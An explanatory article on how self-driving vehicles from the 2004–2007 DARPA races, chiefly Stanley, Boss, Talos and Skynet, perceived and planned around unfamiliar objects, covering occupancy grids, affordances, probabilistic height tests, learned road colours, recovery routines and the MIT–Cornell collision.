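# How self-driving vehicles handle objects they were not programmed for, from the DARPA Grand Challenges to 2026

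## What a vehicle must know about an object before it can plan around it

Software steers, brakes and accelerates a self-driving vehicle, using data from sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) and usually a stored map of the roads. Engineers write or train this software in advance, and they cannot list every object the vehicle will encounter, such as a mattress that has fallen off a truck, a branch brought down by a storm or a fire hose laid across a street. How the vehicle handles such things depends on its object model, which is whatever the software represents about an object, such as its shape, position, motion, class or likely behaviour. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. For those races, engineers hand-coded most of the tests that the vehicles applied to objects,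 writing them as explicit rules and thresholds. Later vehicles rely more on learned models, whose behaviour comes from data rather than written rules.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles an hour along a two-lane road at dusk, and a dark shape lies in its lane 40 metres ahead, three seconds away. Is the shape an object or a shadow? If it is an object, is it a flattened box, a strip of truck tyre, a dog or something else? Will it move? Can the car drive over it? If not, may the car cross the centre line to get past?

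Answering these questions takes different kinds of evidence. Lidar is good for the first because it measures height, and a shadow has none. A camera is better at telling a dog from a tyre. No ordinary sensor on a car measures how heavy or stiff a distant object is, so the software has to infer from other clues whether the car can drive over it. Whether the car may cross the line depends on traffic law as well as the road ahead.

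### From sensor to steering

The usual design handles all this in stages. Sensors deliver raw measurements, and perception software turns them into the object model. Prediction software extends that model a few seconds into the future. The planner chooses a path and speed through the predicted scene, and control software converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, describe the winner of the 2005 race as this sort of pipeline, with data running in one direction from the sensors to the motors. The planner in such a pipeline works only from the model, so if perception discards the dark shape as noise, the planner cannot plan around it.

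The object model can take several forms, and most vehicles use more than one. An occupancy grid is a map of small cells, each marked occupied, free or unknown, with no record of what fills it. The dark shape becomes a patch of perhaps a dozen occupied cells, and a tyre or a sleeping dog of the same size would produce the same patch. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) used a similar grid for stationary obstacles in Boss, the vehicle that won the 2007 race. They write in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* that the grid took little computation and held enough information for motion planning, but that it "makes no attempt to classify the type of obstacle".

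To plan around a moving object, a vehicle needs a track, which is the software's running estimate of that object's position and motion. A typical track describes a cyclist 20 metres ahead who is pulling away at four metres a second. If the dark shape stands up and trots towards the verge, the grid shows only that some cells have emptied and others have filled, while a track links those changes to a single object with a speed and a heading.

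A class is a category label, such as "cyclist" or "debris". Software uses it mainly to predict how an object will move. If the software labels a rectangle "car", it can expect the object to follow the lane, but it should not expect this if it labels the same rectangle "dog". A wrong label therefore leads the software to make wrong assumptions about the object's movement.

The planner then needs a way to compare paths. A cost map gives each cell a score, higher for ground the car should avoid, and the planner looks for a path with a low total. For example, a cell of clear asphalt might score 1, a cell of gravel shoulder 5, and the cell with the dark shape 1,000. Going straight through nine cells of asphalt and the shape totals 9 + 1,000 = 1,009. Swerving through four cells of asphalt and six of shoulder totals 4 + 30 = 34, so the car swerves. If the shape instead scores 20, because it is flat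 and probably soft, going straight totals 29, and the car drives over it. The planner is the same in both cases, and only the shape's score differs. That score may come from a height threshold that an engineer set or from a model that engineers fitted to examples.

A fitted model's training distribution is the range of data it learned from, including how often each kind of thing appears. A year of recordings from Californian motorways will contain millions of cars, a few mattresses and quite possibly no overturned horseboxes. If the recordings contain none, an overturned horsebox is out-of-distribution for a model trained on them, meaning it is unlike the training data. The model still returns an answer, often the most similar class it was trained on, and can assign that answer high confidence.

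### What a thing allows, and to whom

Whether the car can drive over the shape depends on the car as much as on the shape. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for this kind of property. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, he defined the affordances of the environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. His first example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. Gibson concluded that an affordance, unlike a length in physics, can't be measured without reference to the animal.

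A kerb shows the same thing for vehicles. Let the kerb be 15 centimetres high. A truck with 30 centimetres of clearance can climb it slowly; a sports car with 11 centimetres will strike it with its nose. The kerb is passable for the truck and impassable for the car. Psychologists have put this sort of relation into numbers. Ugur and Şahin (2010), in *Traversability*, recount the stair-climbing experiments of Warren, who in 1984 expressed climbability as a ratio between the height of a step and the length of the climber's leg, and argued that the critical value is the same for people of different sizes. The matching ratio for the kerb, height over clearance, is 0.5 for the truck and about 1.4 for the sports car. (Clearance is not the whole story, of course. Wheel diameter, suspension and speed all come into it.)

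Roboticists use "traversability" or "navigability" for the affordance of being drivable, meaning that a given vehicle can drive somewhere at acceptable risk. In *Does It Help a Robot Navigate to Call Navigability an Affordance?*, Hertzberg, Lingemann and colleagues (2008) argue that no "objective navigability" exists. They simulated a low robot and a tall robot in the same room full of tables. The low robot could drive straight under the table-tops to its target, but the tall one found the direct path blocked and had to explore for another way. They write the property as Navigable(agent, region), which means that the agent can move to any location in the region. A map that labels a patch of ground "drivable" omits the agent, which is harmless as long as everyone using the map remembers which vehicle it was made for.

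Hertzberg and colleagues also see limits to the idea, and they answer no to the question in their title. They argue that relabelling a robot's existing control code as an affordance does not make the robot any better at driving, and that the insight remains the designer's. They think the idea is valuable as a shared term that each robot can implement in its own way.

Gibson argued that perceiving an affordance does not require classifying an object. A person can see that a stone would work as a missile, a paperweight or a hammer, whatever they call it. Similarly, a car need not recognise a mattress to find that it is too tall to drive over, which helps when the car meets unfamiliar objects. But an empty paper sack and a lump of concrete can have the same outline, and recognising the material may be the only way to tell them apart before impact. Gibson also acknowledged that perceivers can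 get affordances wrong. In his example, an adult mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it because too little in the light reaching the eye indicates a barrier.

### Four things to do about a new object

A vehicle that encounters an unfamiliar object can stop for it, steer around it, drive over or through it, move it, or use it. Some of these responses require the vehicle to know much more about the object than others do.

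To stop for an object, the software needs to register only that something solid occupies the lane and how far away it is. Steering around the object also requires knowing how much space it takes up, having some idea of whether it will move, and finding a free strip of road beside it. Neither maneuver requires knowing what the object is made of. In both cases the vehicle treats the object as occupied space to keep out of, so it can respond sensibly to things that no engineer ever considered.

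Before driving over or through the object, the software has to predict what contact will do to the vehicle and to the object. Ugur and Şahin describe an affordance in these terms, as an effect that follows when an agent applies a behaviour to some part of its surroundings. For the dark shape, the behaviour is driving straight on, and the effect might be a soft thump, a torn brake line or a dead animal. They point out that a robot that only avoids contact responds the same way to a solid wall and to a balloon it could push aside.

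A vehicle must know even more about an object to move it or use it. It might nudge a swinging gate open with its bumper, or run its wheels along a plank to cross a rut. Gibson remarks that people reshape their surroundings to change what those surroundings make possible for them, and a vehicle that pushes a branch out of the lane would do the same on a small scale.

A novel affordance is a possible action with an object that no engineer listed and that the vehicle must infer for itself. A vehicle can exploit one only by driving over or through the object, or by moving or using it. Even these actions don't always involve a novel affordance. If an engineer has written a rule that anything under ten centimetres is drivable, a car that rolls over an unfamiliar flat object is applying that rule and has inferred nothing about the object beyond its height.

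A vehicle can stop for an object it could safely drive over, or drive into one that will trap it. Both mistakes occurred in DARPA's first race, in the Mojave Desert in 2004. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the truck TerraMax several times sensed bushes near the road, backed up and corrected itself, and could get no further than mile 1.2. TerraMax weighed 30,000 pounds when it raced again the next year, so it could presumably have flattened most desert shrubs. Another entry ran into some wire and became hopelessly tangled. Wire is hard for any test based on size, because it is thinner than almost everything else on the ground but can still trap a vehicle. A third vehicle halted for passing traffic and then could not get past a football-sized rock.

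The two errors are not equally serious, at least on a public road. Stopping for a paper bag wastes time and may annoy or endanger the driver behind, but driving over a child whom the software has mistaken for a paper bag is a catastrophe. Cautious engineers would presumably set their thresholds so that vehicles stop and swerve too often, and allow contact only where they are very sure it is safe.

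### Objects that matter for what they mean

A traffic cone weighs a few kilograms, and almost any car can flatten one. Drivers still keep clear of it, since it means somebody has closed that piece of road, perhaps because there is a trench behind it.

Urmson and colleagues list traffic cones alongside buildings and parked cars as examples of static obstacles, which is a reasonable grouping for avoiding collisions. But cones can also mark off a hazard, as when a line of them, four metres apart, runs diagonally across a lane in front of a trench. On an occupancy grid, these cones appear as small occupied patches, with enough free space between them for a car two metres wide. A planner that had only the grid could steer the car between two cones and into the trench.

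Gibson writes that a postbox lets a person post a letter only where a postal service exists to collect it. Similarly, a cone closes a lane only among drivers who share the convention. Physical passability depends on the object and the vehicle, whereas rule-based passability depends on the object and on law and custom. Lidar can measure a cone's shape very precisely, but it cannot detect the law or custom that gives the cone its meaning.

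A road can also be legally open but unsafe to drive on. A green light may lead into a flooded underpass, where water may get into the engine. Traffic rules are also hard to write down because their exceptions depend on circumstances. A driver may well cross a line to pass the dark shape, though she would normally stay behind it. Urmson and colleagues wrote that the component of Boss that held the traffic rules also encoded "how and when these rules should be violated".

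### Three races and a misleading phrase

The DARPA races gave engineers their first large public test of these choices. On 13 March 2004, none of the 15 qualifying vehicles came close to finishing a 142-mile desert course from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada; the best of them got 7.4 miles. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that 23 vehicles attempted a 132-mile desert course on 8 October 2005 and five completed it, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. In the Urban Challenge, on 3 November 2007, vehicles drove the streets of a former air base at Victorville, California, among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Boss, from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University, took first place. MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared* (2007) reported that the judges combined finishing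 time with conduct on the road to choose the winner.

The published accounts of the leading vehicles describe thresholds, motion models and rules much more than any catalogue of known objects with an instruction attached to each. Boss, for example, flagged an obstacle as moving when its estimated speed rose above a noise threshold. Stanley's software did include a database server, but Thrun and colleagues report that it held the coordinates of the course. Even then, engineers did not write every test by hand. DARPA described the 2005 race as in large measure a contest between programs that could "learn" how navigable and impassable ground look to a sensor.

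A catalogue fails on an unknown object because it has no entry for it, though an engineer can program a response to a missing entry. With a height threshold, every object that the sensors measure falls on one side or the other, so the vehicle has a definite response even to an object nobody anticipated, but it gives no sign that the case was unusual. Anyone who knows the threshold and the object's true height can predict that response, as long as the sensors measure the height correctly.

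## Stanley in the 2005 desert race

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser scanners and a colour camera on its roof rack. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 waypoints with corridor widths and speed limits, so Stanley did not have to choose a route. Its software had to work out what lay inside the corridor, which was 3 to 30 metres wide, and steer around anything the car could not drive over. It had little traffic to deal with, because DARPA paused the slower robot whenever a faster one caught up with it.

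Carnegie Mellon's team, whose two vehicles also finished, relied partly on people to find unfamiliar objects before the race. According to *Say Hello to Stanley*, a magazine profile of the Stanford team, 12 analysts in a tent by the start line studied the terrain and marked boulders, fence posts and ditches on the vehicles' map. The Carnegie Mellon team's account, *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*, also describes human preplanning as a source of reliability. Stanford's team ran only a 20-second program that smoothed the waypoints into a curve, so Stanley had to find every rock with its own sensors.

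### A map of heights

The five laser scanners pointed forward and slightly down. Each swept a line across the ground 75 times a second and took 181 distance readings per sweep, so together they took about 68,000 readings a second. The software combined each reading with its estimate of the car's pose (position and tilt) to get a point in three dimensions. It then assigned the point to a cell in an occupancy grid.

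A cell counted as occupied if two nearby points differed in height by more than a threshold, which was 15 centimetres in the test that Thrun and colleagues report. A cell with at least one point but no such pair counted as free, and a cell with no points counted as unknown.

When Stanley approaches a rock 20 centimetres high, one beam strikes the top and another strikes the dirt in front. The two points differ in height by 20 centimetres, so the map cell is marked as occupied. Stanley's map did not identify objects by type. According to the magazine profile, researchers on earlier self-driving projects had listed recognisable things, such as trees, boulders and painted lines, and written a response for each. Thrun notes in *Toward Robotic Cars*, a later review, that Stanford's 2007 vehicle, Junior, also sorted obstacles by height and could roughly separate kerbs, cars and tall trees.

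Stanley's three categories were enough for it to overtake another robot. At mile 101.5, DARPA paused H1ghlander, a Hummer that was one of Carnegie Mellon's vehicles, and Stanley drove past it. The race rules let the passing vehicle treat the paused one as a static obstacle, so Stanley's software did not have to recognize H1ghlander as a vehicle.

The planner ran ten times a second. It compared paths that shifted the car left or right by different amounts, some gradually and some in a sharp swerve, and penalised paths that crossed obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road. The last penalty mattered a lot because rocks, brush and fence posts mostly sit along the edges of desert roads, so a car that keeps to the middle avoids most of them without detecting them.

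Stanley's planner gave unknown cells no higher penalty than free ones. Thrun and colleagues designed it this way so that the car would not swerve around gaps in the map or shiny surfaces such as puddles. But a steep-sided hole whose bottom the lasers could not reach would presumably also show up as unknown cells, so the car might drive into it.

### Phantom obstacles

The height test is simple, but it depends on knowing exactly how the car is tilted. If the estimated pitch is wrong by half a degree, a point on flat ground 30 metres ahead appears about 26 centimetres too high or too low. An error of 0.3 degrees is enough to exceed a 15-centimetre threshold at that distance. On the team's labelled test ground, the plain height test marked 12.6% of the drivable area as obstacle, and some of these false obstacles were large enough to force the car off the road. A system that measured the car's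 position and orientation accurately enough to prevent them would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Thrun and colleagues found a simpler remedy when they plotted the false height differences against time. Points measured almost simultaneously agreed well, and the large errors came from pairs measured further apart in time. This happens because two points from the same instant share the same pose error, which cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. Points measured a second apart have different errors, so the subtraction leaves the difference between them.

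The team therefore modelled the error in a height difference as a normal distribution with a variance proportional to the time between the two readings. The typical error, or standard deviation, is the square root of the variance, so it becomes ten times larger when the time between readings is a hundred times longer. The software calculated the probability that the true height difference exceeded the threshold, and marked an obstacle only when that probability was high.

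Suppose two points differ in measured height by 18 centimetres and the threshold is 15. If the lasers took the readings close together in time, with an assumed typical error of 1 centimetre, the difference is three standard deviations above the threshold. The probability that the true difference exceeds 15 centimetres is about 99.9%, and the software marks the cell as occupied. If the readings are far enough apart for the typical error to reach 10 centimetres, the difference is only 0.3 standard deviations above the threshold. The probability falls to about 62%, which is weak evidence for a rock, so the software leaves the cell unmarked.

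The paper gives 0.05 as an example of the confidence threshold, which is best read as the largest acceptable chance that an obstacle is not real. On that reading, the software marks a cell only when the probability of a real obstacle is at least 95%. As printed, however, the formula marks an obstacle whenever the probability of exceeding the height threshold is greater than the confidence threshold, which would make the phantom obstacles worse. With a typical error of 10 centimetres, two points measured at the same height still have a 13% chance of truly differing by more than 15 centimetres, so the test would mark flat ground as an obstacle.

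Under that interpretation, two points with a 1-centimetre error must differ in height by about 17 centimetres to count as an obstacle, and two points with a 10-centimetre error by about 31. A rock 25 centimetres high would therefore go unmarked if every pair of readings on it had the larger error. It would be marked once two readings taken close together covered its top and the ground beside it.

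The test also required little computation. Each reading in a cell set an upper and a lower limit, and a later reading outside those limits would indicate an obstacle. The software needed to keep only the two readings that set the tightest limits.

### Tuning the test from a human driver

The team still had to set the height threshold, the confidence threshold and the numbers that described how the error grew, which it did by fitting them to data. To collect the data, a person drove the car only over ground clear of obstacles, and the software labelled every cell the car had crossed as drivable. It labelled a stripe on either side as obstacle, at a distance the engineers set by hand based on the width of the road.

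A search program then adjusted the parameters one at a time. It changed each by a fixed step, rescored the map on the recorded drive and kept the change if the score improved. When no step helped, it halved the step size, and it stopped once the steps were very small. Because the program could also change the height threshold, the 15 centimetres in the reported test may not be the value Stanley used in the race.

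On separate test data, the share of drivable ground that the software wrongly marked as obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%. This drop reflects the probabilistic test and the tuning together, so it does not show how much either contributed. Stanley did not identify objects, so the magazine profile is wrong to describe nearly the same numbers as the rate at which the car "incorrectly identified objects".

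A test that never marked anything as an obstacle would also score well on that measure, so the roadside stripes matter as a check. The share of the stripes marked as obstacle hardly changed, going from 22.6% to 22.0%, which suggests that the new test had not simply stopped detecting things. The share is far below 100% because most of the ground beside a desert road is flat. Nobody had labelled the rocks individually, so the check can't show how many real rocks the map missed. Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron (2006), in *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving*, report that the method identifies obstacles with nearly 100% accuracy at up to 35 miles an hour, but the stripes are too crude a measure to support that claim.

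Stanley detected phantom obstacles again during the race, for a reason the error model did not cover. The laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each, and nearly all the stalls came between miles 22 and 35. The readings then carried the wrong times, so the software could combine a reading with the car's pose from a different moment. At 25 miles an hour, the car travels 3 to 12 metres during a stall. Four of the stalls caused significant swerves. In one, Stanley drove briefly on the bank beside the road, and in another it swerved on an open lake bed with nothing in front of it.

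The bank happened to be drivable, and the car lost only time. But the team had stopped development after 418 test miles without a failure that required a human driver to intervene, and the software still reacted to obstacles that did not exist. Predicting those swerves would have required knowing both the height rule and that the clock readings would be wrong.

### Learning the colour of the road

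The laser map extended about 22 metres ahead, far enough for Stanley to avoid obstacles at 25 miles an hour. Based on the 2004 course, the team estimated that Stanley would need to reach 35 miles an hour. The camera could see much further, but its colour images contained no height measurements, and a desert road looks different depending on the surface, the light and the dust on the lens.

Stanley used its laser map to give the camera software examples of drivable ground. The software took a four-sided patch, typically between 10 and 20 metres ahead, where the laser map showed every cell as free. It located the same patch in the camera image, used those pixels as samples, and looked for similar colours further up the road. Roboticists call this self-supervised learning, because one part of the system, rather than a person, labels the training data for another.

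The software stored the colours as a mixture of Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a cloud in the space of red, green and blue values, with an average colour, a spread and a count of the pixels it summarises. One cloud might represent sunlit gravel and another the same gravel in shadow. For each image, the software summarised the sample patch as a few new clouds and compared each with the clouds already in memory. It measured the distance between two clouds relative to their spread, so a given colour difference mattered less when both clouds were broad.

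If a new cloud was close to a stored one, the software merged them, weighting each by its pixel count. For example, merging a stored cloud with an average red value of 150 from 900 pixels and a new one with 170 from 100 pixels gives an average of 152. Merging let the model follow slow changes in the light. If the new cloud was far from every stored one, the software saved it as a new colour of drivable ground, replacing the cloud with the lowest pixel count if the memory was full. It also reduced all the counts slightly after each update, so that older data counted for less.

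The software classed a pixel as drivable if its colour was close to one of the stored clouds and it was in a region connected to the sample patch. When Stanley drove from pavement onto grass at the qualifying event, the software adapted in less than a second and still marked hay bales as obstacles.

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside Thrun's review, explains why such a simple model worked. It is hard to build a visual detector that recognises drivable ground in all lighting and on all terrain, but a simple model is often good enough for any one set of conditions. Stanley's software kept replacing its model as conditions changed.

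The team also tried a method that learned from examples of both drivable and undrivable ground. Neither method was clearly better, and the team chose the colour clouds because that method needed no examples of undrivable ground, which are hard to find on an open lake bed. In tests on the 2004 course, it recognised about 90% of the drivable surface on flat roads at 10 to 20 metres and 69% beyond 50 metres. On mountain roads, it recognised 88% and 55% at the same distances.

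### Why the camera controlled only speed

The drive from pavement onto grass also shows the method's main weakness. While the sample patch contained only pavement, the software classified the grass ahead as undrivable, although the car could drive on it. The classification changed only when the patch reached the grass and the laser map showed that the grass was flat. If the planner had steered by the camera map, the car would have turned away from the grass and might never have got close enough for the laser map to correct the mistake.

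Thrun and colleagues therefore did not use the camera map to steer. If it showed no drivable corridor within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles an hour, which was slow enough to rely on the laser map instead. Unfamiliar grass then delayed the car by a few seconds, and the height test determined whether the car drove onto it.

An older experiment shows what can happen without this restriction. According to the magazine profile, Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a Humvee's software in 1991 by recording his own driving. The model then steered the vehicle along motorways, but swerved dangerously at a bridge. Pomerleau spent weeks on the data before he found that the model had learned to keep a certain distance from the roadside grass, which was absent on the bridge.

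The camera's mistakes could still be dangerous even though it affected only Stanley's speed. If it wrongly showed clear road, Stanley could approach an obstacle at 35 miles an hour with only the laser map's 22 metres in which to react. Assuming the car braked at half the acceleration of gravity, it would need about 25 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 13 metres from 25 miles an hour, so it would have to swerve. Such mistakes did occur in tests on the 2004 course, where the camera software wrongly accepted 3.7% of undrivable ground on flat roads and 2.6% on mountain roads.

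The camera map limited Stanley to 25 miles an hour for 13.1% of the distance. Without the camera, that limit would have applied everywhere, and Thrun and colleagues estimate that Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, "possibly behind" Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. In *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006) claim more strongly that the race logs prove Stanley could not have won without the camera. The more cautious wording seems right, because the camera saved only an estimated 11 minutes.

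The team gave control of steering to the laser map, the only one that could measure the height of the ground. The two long-range sensors, the camera and the radar, could not measure height, so a possible obstacle beyond laser range would only have slowed the car. The team planned to use the radar this way but left it out of the race after trouble with its computer connection. The choice was not simply a preference for hand-written rules over learning, since the radar involved no learned model and the laser test had learned parameters. Learning could adjust the numbers in that test but could not replace it with a different test.

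This arrangement made the learned part easier to reason about. The colours the camera software would accept at mile 80 depended on the ground it had sampled on the way, so nobody could have listed them in advance. But an engineer could predict that a wrong colour might slow the car to 25 miles an hour or fail to slow it. Some of that simplicity was lost in later road vehicles, when engineers trained models to produce the occupancy grid itself.

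The height test was easier to predict than the colour model, but it captured much less of what matters about an object. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that Stanley's software could not distinguish tall grass from rocks. Both stand well above 15 centimetres, so the car would have steered around grass that it could have driven through. Later off-road robots learned from experience to tell the two apart.

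## Boss, Talos and Skynet in the 2007 Urban Challenge

Stanley met little traffic in the desert, but the finalists of the 2007 race shared the streets with one another and with about 50 cars driven by people. The robots needed to tell which objects might move, because a car waiting at a stop line blocks the way like a concrete barrier but will probably drive off in a few seconds.

Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon's team, relied on where an object was and whether it had recently moved. Talos, MIT's Land Rover, relied on speed alone. Skynet, Cornell University's Tahoe, estimated which set of objects had most probably produced its sensor readings. All three finished the race, but Talos and Skynet collided during it, and their teams published a joint analysis of the vehicles' logs.

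### How Boss decided what was a vehicle

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes a world model with a grid of static obstacles, a list of moving objects and an estimate of Boss's own position on the road. Each entry in the list was a track that used one of two models. The box model gave the object a fixed length and width and assumed that it steered like a car. The point model gave it a position, speed and acceleration but no size. The software chose between them by a vote among the sensors. For example, a laser scan that picked out the edges of a car could support the box model, while a lone radar return might support only the point model.

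Boss's tracker had no vehicle classifier and instead kept two yes-or-no flags for each object. The "moving" flag was on while the object's speed was clearly different from zero. The "observed moving" flag came on once the object had moved for about 0.4 seconds and stayed on until it had been still for about 10 seconds. A car that had just pulled up at a stop sign no longer had the "moving" flag but still had the "observed moving" flag, so Boss would queue behind it. A car parked half off the road had neither flag, and Boss could ignore it when choosing a following distance.

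Urmson and colleagues summarise the resulting rule in their list of lessons. Boss classified an object as a vehicle if it was in a lane or a parking lot and the sensors had recently detected it moving, and as a non-vehicle otherwise. This worked on the Victorville course partly because there were no pedestrians, so anything moving along a lane was almost certainly a car.

Under this rule, Boss waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car if the object was already stationary in the lane when Boss arrived. Boss had no evidence except movement to tell a car that might drive off from a barrel that would not, and neither had moved. The team points out that the wait looked reasonable behind a car but unreasonable behind a barrel.

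An object's location could also cause errors. At the qualifying event, Boss came up behind two cars parked along the edge of the road. They did not stick out far enough to count as stopped vehicles, so the motion planner had to steer around them like any other obstacle. Its settings were too cautious for it to find a way past within the lane. Boss's recovery software took over, but a bug made it choose a goal about 30 metres behind Boss. Boss was reversing towards it when DARPA paused the vehicle. The pause happened to clear the recovery software's memory, and on the next attempt the goal was in the right place.

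The team expected some tracking errors and designed around them. A tracked car could vanish for a moment and return under a new identification number, or appear as several small objects, which would have made it hard to tell which car had reached a four-way stop first. Boss's software therefore drew a small polygon around each stop line, reaching three metres back along the lane, and recorded when any front bumper entered it. It used those times to determine the order of departure, even if a waiting car's identification number had changed.

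### Time as a substitute for recognition

If obstacles spanned the whole road on the static map, Boss also waited about five seconds before treating the road as blocked, in case the obstacles were noise. It then gave that road a large penalty, and the route planner looked for another way.

A person expects a broken-down truck to be gone in an hour or two and a concrete wall to stay. Boss could not tell the two apart, so it gradually reduced the penalty on the blocked road and went back to look. The formula was c = p × 2^(−a/h), where p is the starting penalty, a is the time since Boss last observed the blockage and h is a half-life. Suppose the penalty starts at 2,400 seconds of driving time, the half-life is 10 minutes and the detour adds 300 seconds. The penalty falls to 1,200 seconds after 10 minutes, 600 after 20 and 300 after 30. After that, the penalty is less than the time the detour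 adds, so Boss returns to the blocked road.

Exponential decay also helped when incomplete perception made one barrier look like several, each adding its own penalty. If Boss counted one barrier as four, the total penalty started four times higher but took only two extra half-lives to fall to the same level. A penalty that shrank by a fixed amount each minute would have taken four times as long to disappear. The team acknowledges that decay could also make Boss waste time by repeatedly returning to a blockage that never cleared.

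### Recovery by loosening constraints

In April 2007, six months before the race, *Tartan Racing* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2007) described the team's plan to reuse Boss's parking-lot planner whenever the car had to "creatively find its way out of trouble". The finished recovery system used a series of hand-written steps. Each failure raised the recovery level by one, and higher levels allowed riskier maneuvers, generally further from the car or from its original goal. A step failed if the planner found no path or if the car did not advance 10 metres in 90 seconds.

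The team called the sequence for ordinary lanes "shimmy". If a barrel and some cones left no path that the normal lane planner would accept, Boss went through these steps:

1. It tried to reach a point 20 metres ahead in the lane, then 30, then about 40.
2. It tried to back up 10 metres, to get a different view of the obstruction.
3. It tried the forward points again, shifted by less than five metres.
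4. If there was a lane in the opposite direction, it marked the road as blocked and made a U-turn.
5. On a one-way road, it chose points further and further ahead and dropped the requirement to stay near the lane.

Dropping the lane requirement gave the planner "complete freedom to wander the world arbitrarily". Similar sequences, called "jimmy" and "shake", covered intersections and parking lots, and one called "bake" picked increasingly distant points on the road network when the others had failed. A separate program, "wiggle", ran alongside them. If the car had not moved one metre in five minutes, wiggle picked a random point nearby and sent the car there.

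These sequences worked the same way whatever was blocking Boss, but they were hard to predict. The team wanted a "nonrepeating and novel sequence of recovery goals" for repeated failures, since a car that repeats the same failed maneuver stays stuck. An engineer could not tell from the code alone where a stuck Boss would go next, because that depended on the obstacles, the history of failures and, in the last resort, random numbers.

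Talos had a comparable system, which ran on a timer (Leonard, How and colleagues, 2008, *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*). After 10 seconds without progress, the software cut the margin around obstacles from 30 centimetres to 15, and after 20 seconds to zero. After 30 seconds it allowed the car to cross kerbs, with a high penalty in path planning. If the car was still stuck after two rounds of 80 seconds, the software dropped the lane constraints. It also shrank the outline of the car that it used to check for collisions, leaving out the part behind the rear axle when the car was driving forwards.

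This caused trouble at the qualifying event, where DARPA closed a road with a line of traffic barrels. Talos detected the barrels and stopped. The MIT team had set the software to relax the lane constraints before it declared a road blocked, because the team assumed that a real blockage would be impossible to drive past. The barrels were meant to signal that the road was closed, but they left room to pass, and the software checked only for a physical blockage. Once it relaxed the lane constraints, Talos drove around the barrels and finished its mission.

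The team adjusted the timing, and on the next run Talos turned around at the barrels as it should. It got stuck during a later turn, entered its recovery mode and went back to the original route. That mode let it drive over kerbs, so it set off behind DARPA's observation tent to get around the blockage, and officials stepped in.

Boss's team considered recovery a key element of its win but concluded that recovery had made the software much more complex. Urmson and colleagues suggested that a car could ask a person for help. They counted three occasions in the race when Boss might have done so, and estimated that the help would have saved about 15 minutes.

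### A dust cloud and other surprises

During a U-turn at the qualifying event, Boss put two wheels on a kerb. It raised a cloud of dust as it backed down, then stopped and turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before driving on.

The logs showed that the lasers had detected the dust and the software had entered it in the static grid as an obstacle. Normally, new scans would have cleared those cells once the dust settled. But the dust had risen beside the car, on the edge of the sensors' blind spot. The software did not clear obstacles from that area, presumably because a real obstacle there would also disappear from the scans. Boss could not reverse because the software also treated an overhanging branch behind it as an obstacle. It escaped when its small movements brought the cells back into view.

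Boss's reaction to dust came from several sensible rules acting together, none of them written for dust: treat solid-looking laser returns as obstacles, remember what was in the blind spot, and do not reverse into a branch. The team noticed the problem only after seeing the rules act together. It then used the logs to trace the behaviour to one rule and removed it, so Boss no longer gave the blind spot special treatment.

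During the race itself, Boss was passing an oncoming robot that partly hid the car following it. With only part of that second car visible, Boss's tracker estimated its orientation wrongly and predicted that it was turning into Boss's lane. Boss braked and swerved towards a concrete wall. DARPA happened to pause the whole course at that moment, and when the race resumed, the planner calculated that Boss was too close to the wall to move safely. Boss turned its wheels almost on the spot for about a minute, until its estimate of its own position drifted sideways by about two centimetres, which was enough for the planner to find a path.

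In another incident, Boss stopped behind a car at a stop line and stayed there after the car had left. Before searching for a path, the planner checked that no obstacle occupied the goal, but a bug kept it from updating its list of moving obstacles first. The departed car was still on the list, so every planning attempt failed. Eventually the recovery software made Boss take a U-turn, which added 2.7 kilometres to the route.

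The U-turn came from an ordinary programming error, and more careful review might have caught it. The dust cloud and the swerve, like Stanley's phantom obstacles, are harder to guard against because the planner worked as intended but received false information about the scene.

### The collision from Skynet's side

About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet and Talos arrived one after the other at a junction where vehicles turned onto a one-way loop. Skynet pulled out, stopped, reversed almost to the stop line, moved forward and stopped again. Talos drove up behind it, passed on the left and turned right across its path. Skynet moved forward again and the two collided at low speed, with only minor scrapes. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructs what each vehicle's software represented at each moment.

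Skynet's difficulties began with its map of the lane. Cornell's team had built the lane by joining DARPA's waypoints with straight lines and widening them into a strip, which cuts off part of the real lane at a sharp bend. Concrete barriers on the right occupied much of what was left, and the planner kept Skynet inside the strip. There was so little room that the only path could disappear when the estimated outline of a barrier shifted by a few centimetres, and Skynet braked each time this happened.

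The tracker then added an obstacle that did not exist. It matched laser and radar readings to objects by trying many random assignments and keeping the more probable ones. A wrong assignment could create a phantom obstacle, which remained until enough contrary readings had accumulated. This one lasted about two seconds. By the time the tracker deleted it, the planner had marked the lane as blocked and Skynet had started its recovery sequence, which ran 10 times during the six-hour race.

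Skynet first reversed, then tried the turn again while ignoring small obstacles, but small errors in the laser readings made the path look blocked again. The software then dropped the lane boundaries from its planning, and the barriers still seemed to leave no way through. The team had ruled out a second reverse to prevent an endless loop of reversing and retrying, so Skynet could only wait for the error to clear.

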